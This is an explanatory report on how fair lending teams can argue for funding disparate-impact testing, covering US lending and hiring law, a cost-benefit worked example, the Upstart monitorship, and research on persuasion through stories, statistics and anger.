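The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, which is the most important point for the bank's home equity model. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the Court based its decision on the Act itself, so NCLC concludes that borrowers could still sue. If they win, they can recover their losses, punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

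The duty still applies, but a federal check has probably become less likely. The executive order covers federal agencies generally, and the FDIC manual on how examiners assess disparate impact dates from 2024, before the order. A bank supervised by the FDIC should find out what its examiners cover now instead of relying on that manual.

States have filled part of the gap. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in 2026 to protect people against policies with discriminatory effects.

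Massachusetts had already shown that a state could act alone. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's claims about its student loan models. The attorney general brought the case under the state's general law against unfair business practices, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025). The Fair Housing Act wouldn't have applied, since no home secures a student loan. A team that lists only anti-discrimination statutes could miss a law like the one Massachusetts used.

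The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, an allegation directly relevant to budgets for fairness work. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed governance structure for its use of AI, write and maintain policies, and report regularly to the office on its compliance. Earnest, at least, now faces something like the routine scrutiny that the CFPB gave up.

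Earnest denied the allegations, no court tested them, and other lenders can't judge from a single settlement how likely the office is to investigate them. It is honest to tell executives that a state acted against a lender over untested models, but not that every lender in Massachusetts can expect the same.

New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers home lending, along with employment, housing and other fields. But on September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarizes the complaint.

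The association objects that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also objects that a home lender must prove it had no less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. It argues that the safest response for lenders would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. It also argues that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule.

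If the association has described the burden of proof correctly, the rule gives the bank's team an unusually strong argument for its search budget in New Jersey. A bank that has never looked for an alternative model would struggle to prove that none existed. The association complains that every member lending in the state must now spend money to check for uneven results across groups. It wants the rule gone, so it has a reason to stress the cost, but a complaint from an opponent of the rule is still very strong support for a fair lending team's request. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case the next day, so the team should check its status before using it.

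It is harder to tell how lenders have responded since July 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law-firm briefing, urged creditors not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because they could still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Lenders may or may not have followed this advice. Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before the rule, so the interviews can't show how lenders responded to it, but they give some reason for concern. Several people said the work wouldn't happen without regulatory pressure, and one lawyer explained that testing without a legal mandate could even add to a firm's legal risk, presumably because a bad result could become evidence against it.

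The bank's lawyers may make that last argument to the executive, particularly about personal loans. The team's best answer is to name the state laws that still apply to those loans. The team can also look for signs inside the bank, such as fewer models being tested since July or a quiet cut to the search budget.

### Hiring, where enforcement mostly waits for complaints

Employers have a comparable duty under Title VII, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for complaints, so employers have much less reason to expect it to check a screening tool.

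New York City tried to make such tools more visible with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender disparities, post the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require the tool to pass, so an employer could post an audit with an impact ratio of 0.50 (the same kind of ratio as the AIR) and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply.

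Early compliance looked very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find as of November 2024. Their 44 reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

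The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. The audit requirement applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human decision, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has no such tool, or has concluded that its tool doesn't qualify. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this situation.

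Not publishing an audit can also be safer for a company. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a discrimination case worth far more. This may be one reason nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in employment cases.

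New York City put little pressure on employers to comply with its AI hiring law. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and testified that it had not received a significant number. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller suggests one reason. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

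DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The companies had already published audits, so the review didn't cover employers that had posted nothing.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violators when no one has complained. It responded before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement under Levine, with more money and staff. The forecast concerns the department's work in general, and law firms have some interest in telling clients to expect trouble. An employer's fairness team could fairly say that the chance of a check is low but may be rising.

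The lenders all had fair lending teams, while few New York employers had posted an audit. This contrast supports what the interviewees said about exams but doesn't prove it, because lenders have had decades to build their programs and Local Law 144 was months old when the students checked.

### What an executive can honestly be told

Some duties don't yet have a dependable start date. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include models for assessing people's creditworthiness and tools for screening job applicants. A team at a firm with European business can present these requirements as a reason to plan, but should mention the postponement.

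For the other duties, the team can put the legal position and the chance of a check side by side, as of late 2026:

| Duty | Who enforces it | Likelihood of a check | What an executive can honestly be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unjustified disparate impact in home loans (Fair Housing Act) | Federal agencies, borrowers | Probably lower than before 2025; depends on the bank's own examiners | "This law covers our home equity model, and a borrower can still sue." |
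| Avoid disparate treatment in any loan (ECOA) | CFPB, other financial regulators, borrowers | Still a CFPB priority, with a focus on direct evidence of intent | "We can't use a variable as a deliberate stand-in for race." |
| Avoid disparate impact in other loans (ECOA) | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | Low; the CFPB has stopped looking | "The federal rule no longer requires this, but two lawsuits are challenging the rule." |
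| Avoid disparate impact under state law | State attorneys general and civil rights agencies; sometimes borrowers | Varies by state, usually with no fixed schedule | "Massachusetts settled with a lender for $2.5 million. New Jersey has a strict rule, which the industry is challenging." |
| Avoid discrimination in hiring (Title VII) | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, job applicants | Low unless someone complains | "The duty is real, but nobody inspects us routinely." |
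| Audit hiring tools and publish the results (Local Law 144) | New York City's DCWP | Low so far, possibly rising | "If our tool is covered, we have to publish an audit. The law sets no passing score." |

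## Putting a price on the request

Even an executive who accepts the legal duty will usually ask what doing more would cost. The fraud team and the branch managers want money from the same budget, and many of them bring an estimate of the bank's return. The executive also answers to someone for the year's profit. Some lenders already put fairness in these terms. Black and colleagues found that while many firms judged a fairer model by its statistical performance, others went straight to forecasting how many dollars it would lose.

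If the fair lending team doesn't supply a figure, the executive will have to guess one, so the team is better off making the estimate itself and being open about which parts are weak.

### A worked example

Take the bank's home equity model again. All the figures in this example are invented. The model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, which gives an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70. This time a trial search has turned up an alternative that approves 59.5 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants:

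AIR = 50% ÷ 59.5% = 0.84

The bank gets 2,000 loan applications a year from Black applicants. The current model approves 840 of them and the alternative would approve 1,000, so 160 more people would get a loan. The alternative would approve five fewer of every thousand white applicants.

The alternative predicts defaults slightly less accurately. The bank expects to earn $1.2 million a year less with it, after counting the interest on the extra loans. The team also needs $0.9 million a year for analysts, computing time and better demographic data, so the whole request costs $2.1 million a year.

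The team weighs the price of its request against the cost of a violation, which it estimates at $20 million, including compensation, lawyers and the work of rebuilding the model under a regulator's supervision. Published settlements are a natural starting point for such an estimate, and fair lending staff already follow them closely. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the firm's fair lending team constantly cited new settlements as a reason to raise its standards.

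The request pays for itself if it prevents an expected loss of more than $2.1 million a year:

Break-even chance = $2.1 million ÷ $20 million = 10.5% a year

The calculation uses the reduction in the chance of a loss, which is easy to confuse with the current chance. Suppose the bank has a 12 percent chance of a $20 million loss each year with its current model and would have a 4 percent chance with the alternative. The change reduces the chance by 8 percentage points, which is worth $1.6 million a year, $0.5 million less than the request would cost.

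Many companies outside lending couldn't produce a figure like the 160 applicants, because that requires approval rates for each group. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service, few had direct access to data on race, so most didn't try to test for racial bias.

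### How quickly the answer flips

Changing one input at a time moves the break-even chance a long way:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost of the request | Cost of a violation | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 million | $20 million | 10.5% |
| The alternative costs no profit | $0.9 million | $20 million | 4.5% |
| The alternative costs twice as much profit | $3.3 million | $20 million | 16.5% |
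| A violation costs $50 million | $2.1 million | $50 million | 4.2% |
| A violation costs $5 million | $2.1 million | $5 million | 42% |
| A violation costs $2.5 million | $2.1 million | $2.5 million | 84% |

The last row uses the amount that Earnest, the student loan company, paid Massachusetts. An executive who takes that settlement as the likely penalty will conclude that the request almost never pays. (Earnest also had to overhaul its governance, so the settlement cost it more than $2.5 million.)

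Small disagreements can change the result. If the change removes a 12 percent chance of a $20 million loss, the bank comes out $300,000 ahead, but if its lawyers then lower the estimated cost of a violation to $17 million, it comes out $60,000 behind. The team can also change the result by spreading its costs over several models. If the same $0.9 million pays for searches on three models of similar size, the home equity model's share is $0.3 million and its break-even chance falls to 7.5 percent.

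The bank can use its own loans to estimate the lost profit, within limits. It has much less evidence for estimating the chance of a violation. Examinations are confidential, there are few known lawsuits over algorithms, and enforcement has changed a lot since 2025. The bank's own record doesn't help much either, because even if the chance of a penalty were 15 percent a year, well above the break-even point, about one bank in five would go ten years without one.

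The figure can still settle some cases. If everyone involved thinks the change removes a chance of between 1 and 3 percent, the request isn't justified on financial grounds, and the team shouldn't pretend otherwise. If the plausible range is 20 to 30 percent, it is justified. But if the range is 2 to 20 percent, the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the executive has to decide on some other basis.

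The request costs about $13,000 a year for each additional Black applicant who gets a loan. Whether that is worth paying depends partly on how much the bank cares about those applicants, so executives can legitimately draw on judgment, conscience and concern for reputation when they decide.

### Whether a legal duty has a price

One could object to putting a price on the request because the law prohibits lenders from discriminating, even when paying the penalty would be cheaper than complying. Paying the penalty doesn't make discrimination legal, just as paying a speeding ticket doesn't make speeding legal.

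The legal test for disparate impact supports the objection. The last step of the test is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve the bank's business need, and the $1.2 million in lost profit is relevant to that. The chance that the bank will be caught isn't relevant to any step. A court might therefore accept an executive's argument that the alternative is too expensive, but the argument that nobody will check has no legal basis.

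The best reply is that often nobody knows exactly what the duty requires. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax found that neither regulators nor courts had set a concrete threshold for when a lender must adopt an alternative. Some courts required the alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase from an employment case, and one trial court read this to mean comparable rather than identical. The federal housing department had declined to use the phrase in its Fair Housing Act rule, which required only that another practice could serve the same interests. A bank that turns down an alternative costing $1.2 million a year may therefore have no duty to adopt it. The probability in the calculation includes the chance that a judge would disagree, and weighing that chance is an ordinary part of taking legal advice.

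A second reply is that the law doesn't say how many candidate models a bank must train, and a bank could always train more. Someone has to decide when to stop searching, and they probably can't do so without considering cost.

These replies are fairly convincing for costly alternatives and for the size of the search, but not for an alternative that performs as well as the original. Under the Fair Housing Act, at least, an executive who rejects such a model because enforcement is unlikely is putting a price on breaking the law. The team would do better to leave the break-even calculation out of that conversation and present the switch as compliance.

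### How much accuracy a lender will give up

Most of this depends on what it means for an alternative to perform "as well". Lenders disagree sharply about that, and their arguments involve two common measures.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

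The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS) measures how well a model separates borrowers who later default from those who repay. Suppose that at some cutoff score a model would reject 70 percent of those who default and 20 percent of those who repay. The gap is 50 percentage points, or 0.5. The KS is the largest such gap at any cutoff.

Black and colleagues heard about modelers who would accept no drop in these measures. An outside vendor said that when it showed modelers a baseline with a KS of 0.5 and alternatives that scored 0.4, 0.48 and 0.49, they replied that nothing below 0.5 was viable. Another third party said that modelers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. A drop of that size means ranking one more pair of borrowers wrongly in every million. A former regulator had seen several companies with a "0 change" rule, which they justified by their interest in profit.

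Firms that search more widely tend to allow a drop of 1 or 2 percent. If a firm measures the drop as a share of the original KS, it would reject all three of the vendor's alternatives at a tolerance of 1 percent, could accept the 0.49 model at 2 percent, and could also accept the 0.48 model at 5 percent. The modelers' choice of tolerance can therefore determine whether the bank has a less discriminatory alternative.

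Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always set these tolerances case by case. Model risk and fair lending staff had to "hash it out", and one participant called the question "the source of half of my misery in life".

Two interviewees thought the strict firms were inconsistent. Every credit model gets less accurate as borrowers and the economy change, which modelers call drift. A firm may let a model lose 2.5 or 5 percent of its performance before retraining it. If a drop of that size doesn't matter for the safety of the bank, the vendor asked, why does it matter when the purpose is to reduce a disparity?

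Modelers could answer that a firm tolerates drift because retraining is expensive, and that this is no reason to start with a worse model. An alternative that starts 5 percent behind will also drift, and may end up 10 percent behind. This argument is reasonable on cost but weaker as a legal defense, because a lender that tolerates a 5 percent loss every year will struggle to persuade a court that a 2 percent loss would harm its business. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders have accepted this reasoning and use the same limit, such as a 5 percent drop in KS, for both drift and alternative models.

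The team in the worked example could use this by looking up how much drift the bank tolerated in its last few models before asking for anything. An executive can dismiss a vendor's opinion about acceptable accuracy more easily than the bank's own retraining policy.

### Upstart and its monitor

The best public record of such a dispute comes from Relman Colfax's monitoring of the AI model at Upstart, a fintech firm. Lenders rarely let outsiders publish this much about a working credit model, yet even with good data, the cost of an alternative was hard to estimate.

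The Upstart case began with bad publicity in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, which criticized lenders for using information about applicants' education. The group had requested quotes from Upstart for a $30,000 loan for a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker, changing the college but keeping details like income and savings the same. According to the first monitoring report by Relman Colfax, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

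Upstart disputed the comparison. It said that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed while the advocacy group was collecting them, and that these changes accounted for about half of the price differences. It also said that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 hypothetical applicants. The group replied that any relevant changes in credit score fell outside the period its report covered.

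Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders the same month. In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) signed an agreement that made Relman Colfax a neutral monitor. Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started using graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve minority students. Its regulator, the CFPB, also required it to research less discriminatory models that would meet its business needs, as a condition of a 2020 promise not to take action against the company on certain matters.

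The monitor, which included two firms of technical experts, found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants and treated this as large enough to justify a search. It tried many combinations of inputs and training settings, then compared the results using Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both defaults and early repayment. (Investors lose interest when a borrower repays early.) Lower is better. Most candidates were too inaccurate or didn't improve the AIR, but the monitor examined two closely:

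| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error over Upstart's model | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| AIR for every group tested at 0.90 or above | No | Yes |

At the time, Upstart's partner banks and investors bore most of the losses on bad loans, while Upstart earned a fee for each loan. Either alternative would therefore have increased Upstart's direct income and reduced its partners' expected profit. Upstart still had reason to worry, because disappointed investors could take their money elsewhere.

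The profit figures are less reliable than they look because the monitor had to assume that Upstart's existing model predicted every borrower's behavior correctly, which the monitor knew was false. It found signs that the model overestimated defaults, so some of the applicants the model turned down would have repaid. The monitor also found that Model 2 was essentially as good as the original at predicting defaults alone.

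To decide whether an alternative was accurate enough, the monitor first tested Upstart's model on different portions of the data and found that its average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative within 10 points of the original should also meet the company's needs. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

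The monitor also compared models over time, training a baseline and a fairer alternative on older loans and then testing both on loans from early 2019. The alternative had been 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the training period but was only 0.4 points worse on the later ones, and it did better than the baseline on two of five portions of the data. This is the strongest evidence that the measured loss might matter little in practice. But it is only one test, on a simplified version of Upstart's model, and some information from the later loans had leaked into the alternative's design.

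Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so Relman Colfax recommended that the company apply the same method to later versions instead of adopting Model 2. The parties spent much of the remaining time arguing about the 10-point range. Relman Colfax's final report (2024), which has the same title as the earlier one, describes both positions.

Upstart compares two models directly on the same borrowers. Suppose two runners race each other on 15 windy days. The wind changes their times by ten seconds, but one runner wins by about two seconds nearly every day. Upstart's method would find a real difference between the runners. The monitor's method compares the two-second gap with the wind's ten-second effect to judge whether the gap matters.

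Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate on a given set of loans. But the legal test is whether the alternative would reasonably serve the business, and for that the size of the difference matters more than whether it is real. The monitor's range can also miss a small disadvantage that disappears in one year's noise but still costs investors money over ten years. And the range narrows with more testing. The monitor calculated that Upstart's usual procedure would give a range closer to 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met.

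Upstart also argued that it differed from an ordinary bank because it depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy. The monitor wasn't persuaded, but agreed that a court might side with Upstart. It warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because the original was built to do as well as possible on the measure the lender uses to compare them. Even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

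Upstart said its own approach could also reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this. The company had also developed a newer search technique. Citing operational costs, it planned to use the technique to reduce disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it below 0.90 if it proved effective. At an AIR of 0.84, like that of the alternative in the worked example, Upstart would use the new technique under the monitor's rule but usually not under its own.

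Who bears the cost of an alternative may soon change. In July 2026, Upstart (2026) announced that it had received conditional approval to establish its own national bank. According to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026), the bank would replace the partner banks as the main originator of loans on the platform, while investors would keep buying loans. Upstart would then bear the losses on any loans its bank kept, so a less accurate model could cost it more directly than before. The bank also plans to offer loans secured by houses, according to the OCC, the federal regulator that approved it. The Fair Housing Act's ban on disparate impact would apply to those loans.

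## Appealing to emotion

When a cost estimate doesn't settle the matter, the executive has to decide partly on conscience, and the fair lending team can try appealing to it directly. For example, a lawyer described this question to Black and colleagues: "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

The question makes the harm personal, which matters because an executive can study an AIR of 0.70 without picturing anybody. It also makes the executive imagine explaining the bank's test results to someone whose good opinion matters, even though no grandmother will ever read them. The executive will probably feel anticipated shame, an unpleasant feeling about something they haven't done yet and can still avoid.

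The question about Grandma contains no facts, so "this" could mean turning down a request that would cost the bank $2.1 million a year or knowingly discriminating, which deserve very different answers. An executive with a decent business reason can reply that Grandma would understand. Grandmothers are also unreliable judges, since some would have approved of things that fair lending law prohibits. And the question only works on someone who already thinks the disparity is shameful, so an executive who believes that the model simply measures risk will see no reason to be ashamed.

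Not everyone in the study thought appeals to conscience would achieve much. One third party said that nobody did this work out of kindness and that companies did it because "they're afraid of regulation".

### Stories, experience and values

A customer's story can supply some of the missing facts. Take the applicant with a steady income and a leaking roof whom the bank's current model rejects. Her story is true only if she is a real person and the alternative model approves her application when the team runs it. The team therefore can't tell her story while it is still asking for money to search for an alternative, because it doesn't yet know whether any acceptable model would approve her.

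The applicant whose story the team tells also has to resemble the others the change would affect. In the worked example, the alternative approves 160 more Black applicants a year. If most of them want to pay off credit cards and the team picks the one with the leaking roof, the executive gets the wrong idea of what the bank would be paying for. Some of the 160 will probably default, and because a house secures each loan, a few could lose their homes. The alternative would also turn down five more of every thousand white applicants, whose stories could move the executive too.

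Sympathy can also lead to the wrong remedy. An executive who feels sorry for the applicant may simply have her loan approved, which costs the bank almost nothing and leaves the model unchanged. The exception may even create a new legal problem, because making exceptions only for applicants who have an advocate treats similar people differently.

A team member could speak from experience. For example, an analyst whose parents earned cash wages might notice that the model treats irregular deposits as a sign of risk. This is relevant because the team can check whether the variable widens the gap between groups. If the analyst says only that another bank refused their parents a mortgage in the 1980s, the story may be true and moving, but it is very weak evidence about this model.

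An appeal to an executive's values works only if the executive holds those values and they are relevant to the decision. If the executive built a career on lending to families that other banks turned away, the team can reasonably ask how the current model fits with that. Quoting the bank's mission statement is much weaker, since the executive may never have read it.

### What advocates at technology companies tried

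The most detailed account of people making such appeals comes from technology companies, not lenders. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI (RAI). Sixteen of them worked at the same company as two of the researchers. Only eight had RAI in their job descriptions. Six others trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised concerns as they came up in their ordinary work.

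The researchers identified 14 strategies, which they grouped under five challenges:

| Challenge | What advocates did |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about RAI | Spoke up when it was relevant; gave real, personal or frightening examples; built an audience and adapted to it |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Showed its business value; pointed to company policy; built on values that colleagues already held |
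| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Acted as partners; stressed shared goals; avoided RAI vocabulary; talked through possible consequences |
| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Asked people with different expertise; wrote short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure how to fix a problem | Accepted gradual progress; relied on networks of colleagues |

Few of these strategies depend on strong feelings. The advocates mostly connected their concerns to something colleagues already wanted, such as a better product. One suggested that if a leader cares about customer feedback, an advocate should have the person who usually presents it present feedback on responsible AI.

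When advocates did appeal to emotion, they usually used examples. Some made fear appeals, which describe a threat to prompt action against it. One advocate would remind a team of an embarrassing incident at the company and explain how colleagues had dealt with it, so that the team could avoid the same position.

Other advocates drew on their own experience. One who grew up in East Africa noticed cultural gaps in the company's work that colleagues missed, and found this useful in starting a team to make its data more globally inclusive. This advocate thought a good personal story "really makes your message land", but claimed only that it sometimes had an impact. Another was active in a Latina community outside work and raised the needs of people who were rarely represented in meetings. Both advocates' experience was relevant to the product as well as moving.

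The advocate from East Africa also described an appeal that went badly wrong early in their career. They had refined the business case for a responsible AI goal with their managers, and they told an executive that the company should care about the issue because its customers did. The executive took this as a claim that the technology was racist and rejected the whole premise. "He kept bringing it back to race and racism," the advocate recalled.

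The advocate had built the presentation around customers, but the executive heard an accusation. Duran and colleagues treat this as a case where the advocate's identity was used against the advocate's own goals. If they are right, careful wording can't fully protect a speaker, because listeners also react to who is speaking. The study includes only the advocate's account, though, and the executive might describe the meeting differently.

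A fair lending team has to talk about race, since the AIR compares racial groups. But it can keep claims about the model separate from claims about the people who built it. An AIR of 0.70 is a measurement and doesn't imply that anyone meant harm. The grandmother question mixes the two kinds of claims, because it is about what "we" are doing and whether we should be ashamed.

Making these appeals also wears people out. One advocate described the strain of the extra unpaid work, the planning, the advocacy itself, and asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again". Many had taken up the subject out of personal passion, so a refusal felt personal. Some doubted that they could keep going. One now worked mostly with people who already cared, which makes sense for somebody with limited time but means not appealing to the reluctant executives.

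Fairness work can stall even when the law requires it. One engineer told Black and colleagues that it took a very long time for the firm's second line even to become open to talking to someone from the business side. The engineer never managed to change much, and said this was partly why they left.

Duran and colleagues recorded what advocates say they do, but didn't measure how often it works. They didn't interview executives as a separate group or track whether any team got funding. The interviews also took place when the American political climate was friendlier to this work. The list of strategies is useful for ideas, but it doesn't show that personal stories work better than numbers.

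### Stories about a person's own system

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested stories experimentally in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. They had noticed that data scientists at a partner organization put minimal effort into the required responsible AI forms. The data scientists had heard the famous cases of race and gender bias so often that they dismissed them as irrelevant to their own projects.

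The researchers therefore built a tool that takes a description of someone's own AI system and uses a language model to write short stories about harm it might cause. They wanted the stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant, and called them "sticky stories". In one, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. Only one employee, David, uses the accessibility elevator, so the algorithm keeps delaying its maintenance. The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours.

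The study had 29 participants, most of whom had no strong prior interest in the subject. Each of them twice tried to identify harms that their own system could cause, first without any stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simpler prompt. The averages were:

| | Group given ordinary stories | Group given sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
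| Time on first task (no stories) | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task (with stories) | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms identified in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms identified in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The kind of story had a very large effect on time. It accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how much longer people spent on the second task, excluding variation explained by other measured factors (partial eta squared = 0.60). But time is an imperfect measure of engagement, because people also slow down when they are confused. The extra harms are stronger evidence of engagement, although the gain was only about one per person.

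Two months later, the researchers asked participants what they had done since. Nine replied, six of whom had seen the sticky stories. Several of those six reported practical changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection. That is encouraging, but people who had made changes may have been more willing to reply.

The study did not involve executives or budgets. Its participants gave up some extra minutes in a research session, while the bank's executive would have to agree to spend $2.1 million a year. The study is most relevant to someone who has never thought about the problem, such as a modeler who considers fairness somebody else's job. It is much less relevant to an executive who has read the test results and already said no.

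The stories were also fictional, and the tool picked the most severe ones. This is reasonable for brainstorming about what could go wrong, but it would be misleading in a budget request, because a story chosen for being extreme and surprising is unlikely to be typical. Nahar and colleagues warn that such stories can sensationalize harm, distract from less visible problems and lose their effect as people grow numb to them.

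The bank's problem is less visible than someone being trapped in an elevator. Its home equity model produces many rejection letters, none of which looks remarkable on its own.

### One person or a statistic

People who recommend telling one person's story often cite the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to help a specific person than to help a much larger number known only through statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied this effect by paying people around a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children.

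Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures, for example that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. In one study, with 159 people, the average donations were:

- $2.38 after reading about Rokia
- $1.14 after reading the statistics
- $1.43 after reading about Rokia and the statistics together

What people read accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in donations. Adding facts about the wider problem reduced the average gift to Rokia by 40 percent.

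Thinking analytically seemed to have a similar effect. In another study, half the participants first learned that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Donations for Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations in response to statistics barely changed, from $1.17 to $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent by making them less generous. In a further study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than those who had just described their feelings. A budget meeting involves a lot of arithmetic, so even on the original findings, a story might lose much of its effect there.

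The original findings may also be wrong. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate them and found no support for the effect. According to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's replication database, the effect explained 0.0 percent of the variation (95 percent confidence interval 0.0 to 0.3 percent). Small and colleagues had found 6 percent in the study that included the lesson.

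The replication isn't quite decisive, because it used hypothetical donations. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) point to a growing number of studies in which hypothetical choices failed to predict behavior in more realistic moral situations, including donating money. The effect could therefore still exist when people give real money, but that possibility isn't new evidence for it, and the original studies had only about 30 to 50 people in each group. A fair lending team shouldn't assume that research has shown one story to be more persuasive than a statistic.

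Even a reliable effect on donors might not carry over to an executive's budget decision. The donors privately gave a few dollars of their own and didn't have to justify it, while an executive spends the bank's money, has to explain the decision to other people and compares the request with others. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologists Kogut and Ritov in which people gave more to one identified victim than to a group when they saw only the victim or only the group, but gave similar amounts when they could compare the two.

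However, the bank's statistics may weaken a story less than the hunger statistics did. Small and colleagues acknowledge that reading about millions of children whom $5 can't help could make a donation feel insignificant. The bank's figure of 160 applicants is the number of people the request would help, so it could make the request seem more worthwhile.

### Anger

A team whose request has been refused twice may well be angry, and anger is the emotion protest movements most obviously rely on. *Examining Anger's Immobilizing Effect on Institutional Insiders' Action Intentions in Social Movements* (DeCelles, Sonenshein and King, 2020) studies whether anger works the same way for employees who support a cause from inside the organization it targets.

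The researchers began with surveys, including one of about 100 finance workers who sympathized with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the financial industry. The angriest workers reported fewer plans to support the movement than the calmer ones. A survey can't show that anger was the cause, so they also ran an experiment, which Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism* (2020) describes.

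All the participants had full-time jobs and cared about a social issue. The researchers assigned half of them to act as insiders, who wrote to their own manager about an issue related to their job. The others acted as outsiders and wrote to a manager at a different organization. Before writing, half of each group described what made them angriest about the issue, and the other half described the issue dispassionately. They then rated how likely they were to take action, on a scale up to 5:

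| | Dispassionate | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Insiders | 4.15 | 3.88 |

Anger made both groups more afraid of harming their careers, but this fear was associated with less willingness to act only among insiders. Their willingness dropped only slightly, by about a quarter of a point, so it is safer to conclude that anger fails to motivate employees than that it reliably discourages them.

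The researchers studied potential allies, not executives. They measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether an angry letter persuaded a manager. Their work is useful if the head of the fair lending team hopes that a sympathetic modeler or branch manager will back the request, since angering them may mostly make them worry about their jobs. DeCelles told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that guilt or compassion might work better, and King suggested loyalty to the company and pride in it, but the researchers haven't tested any of these.

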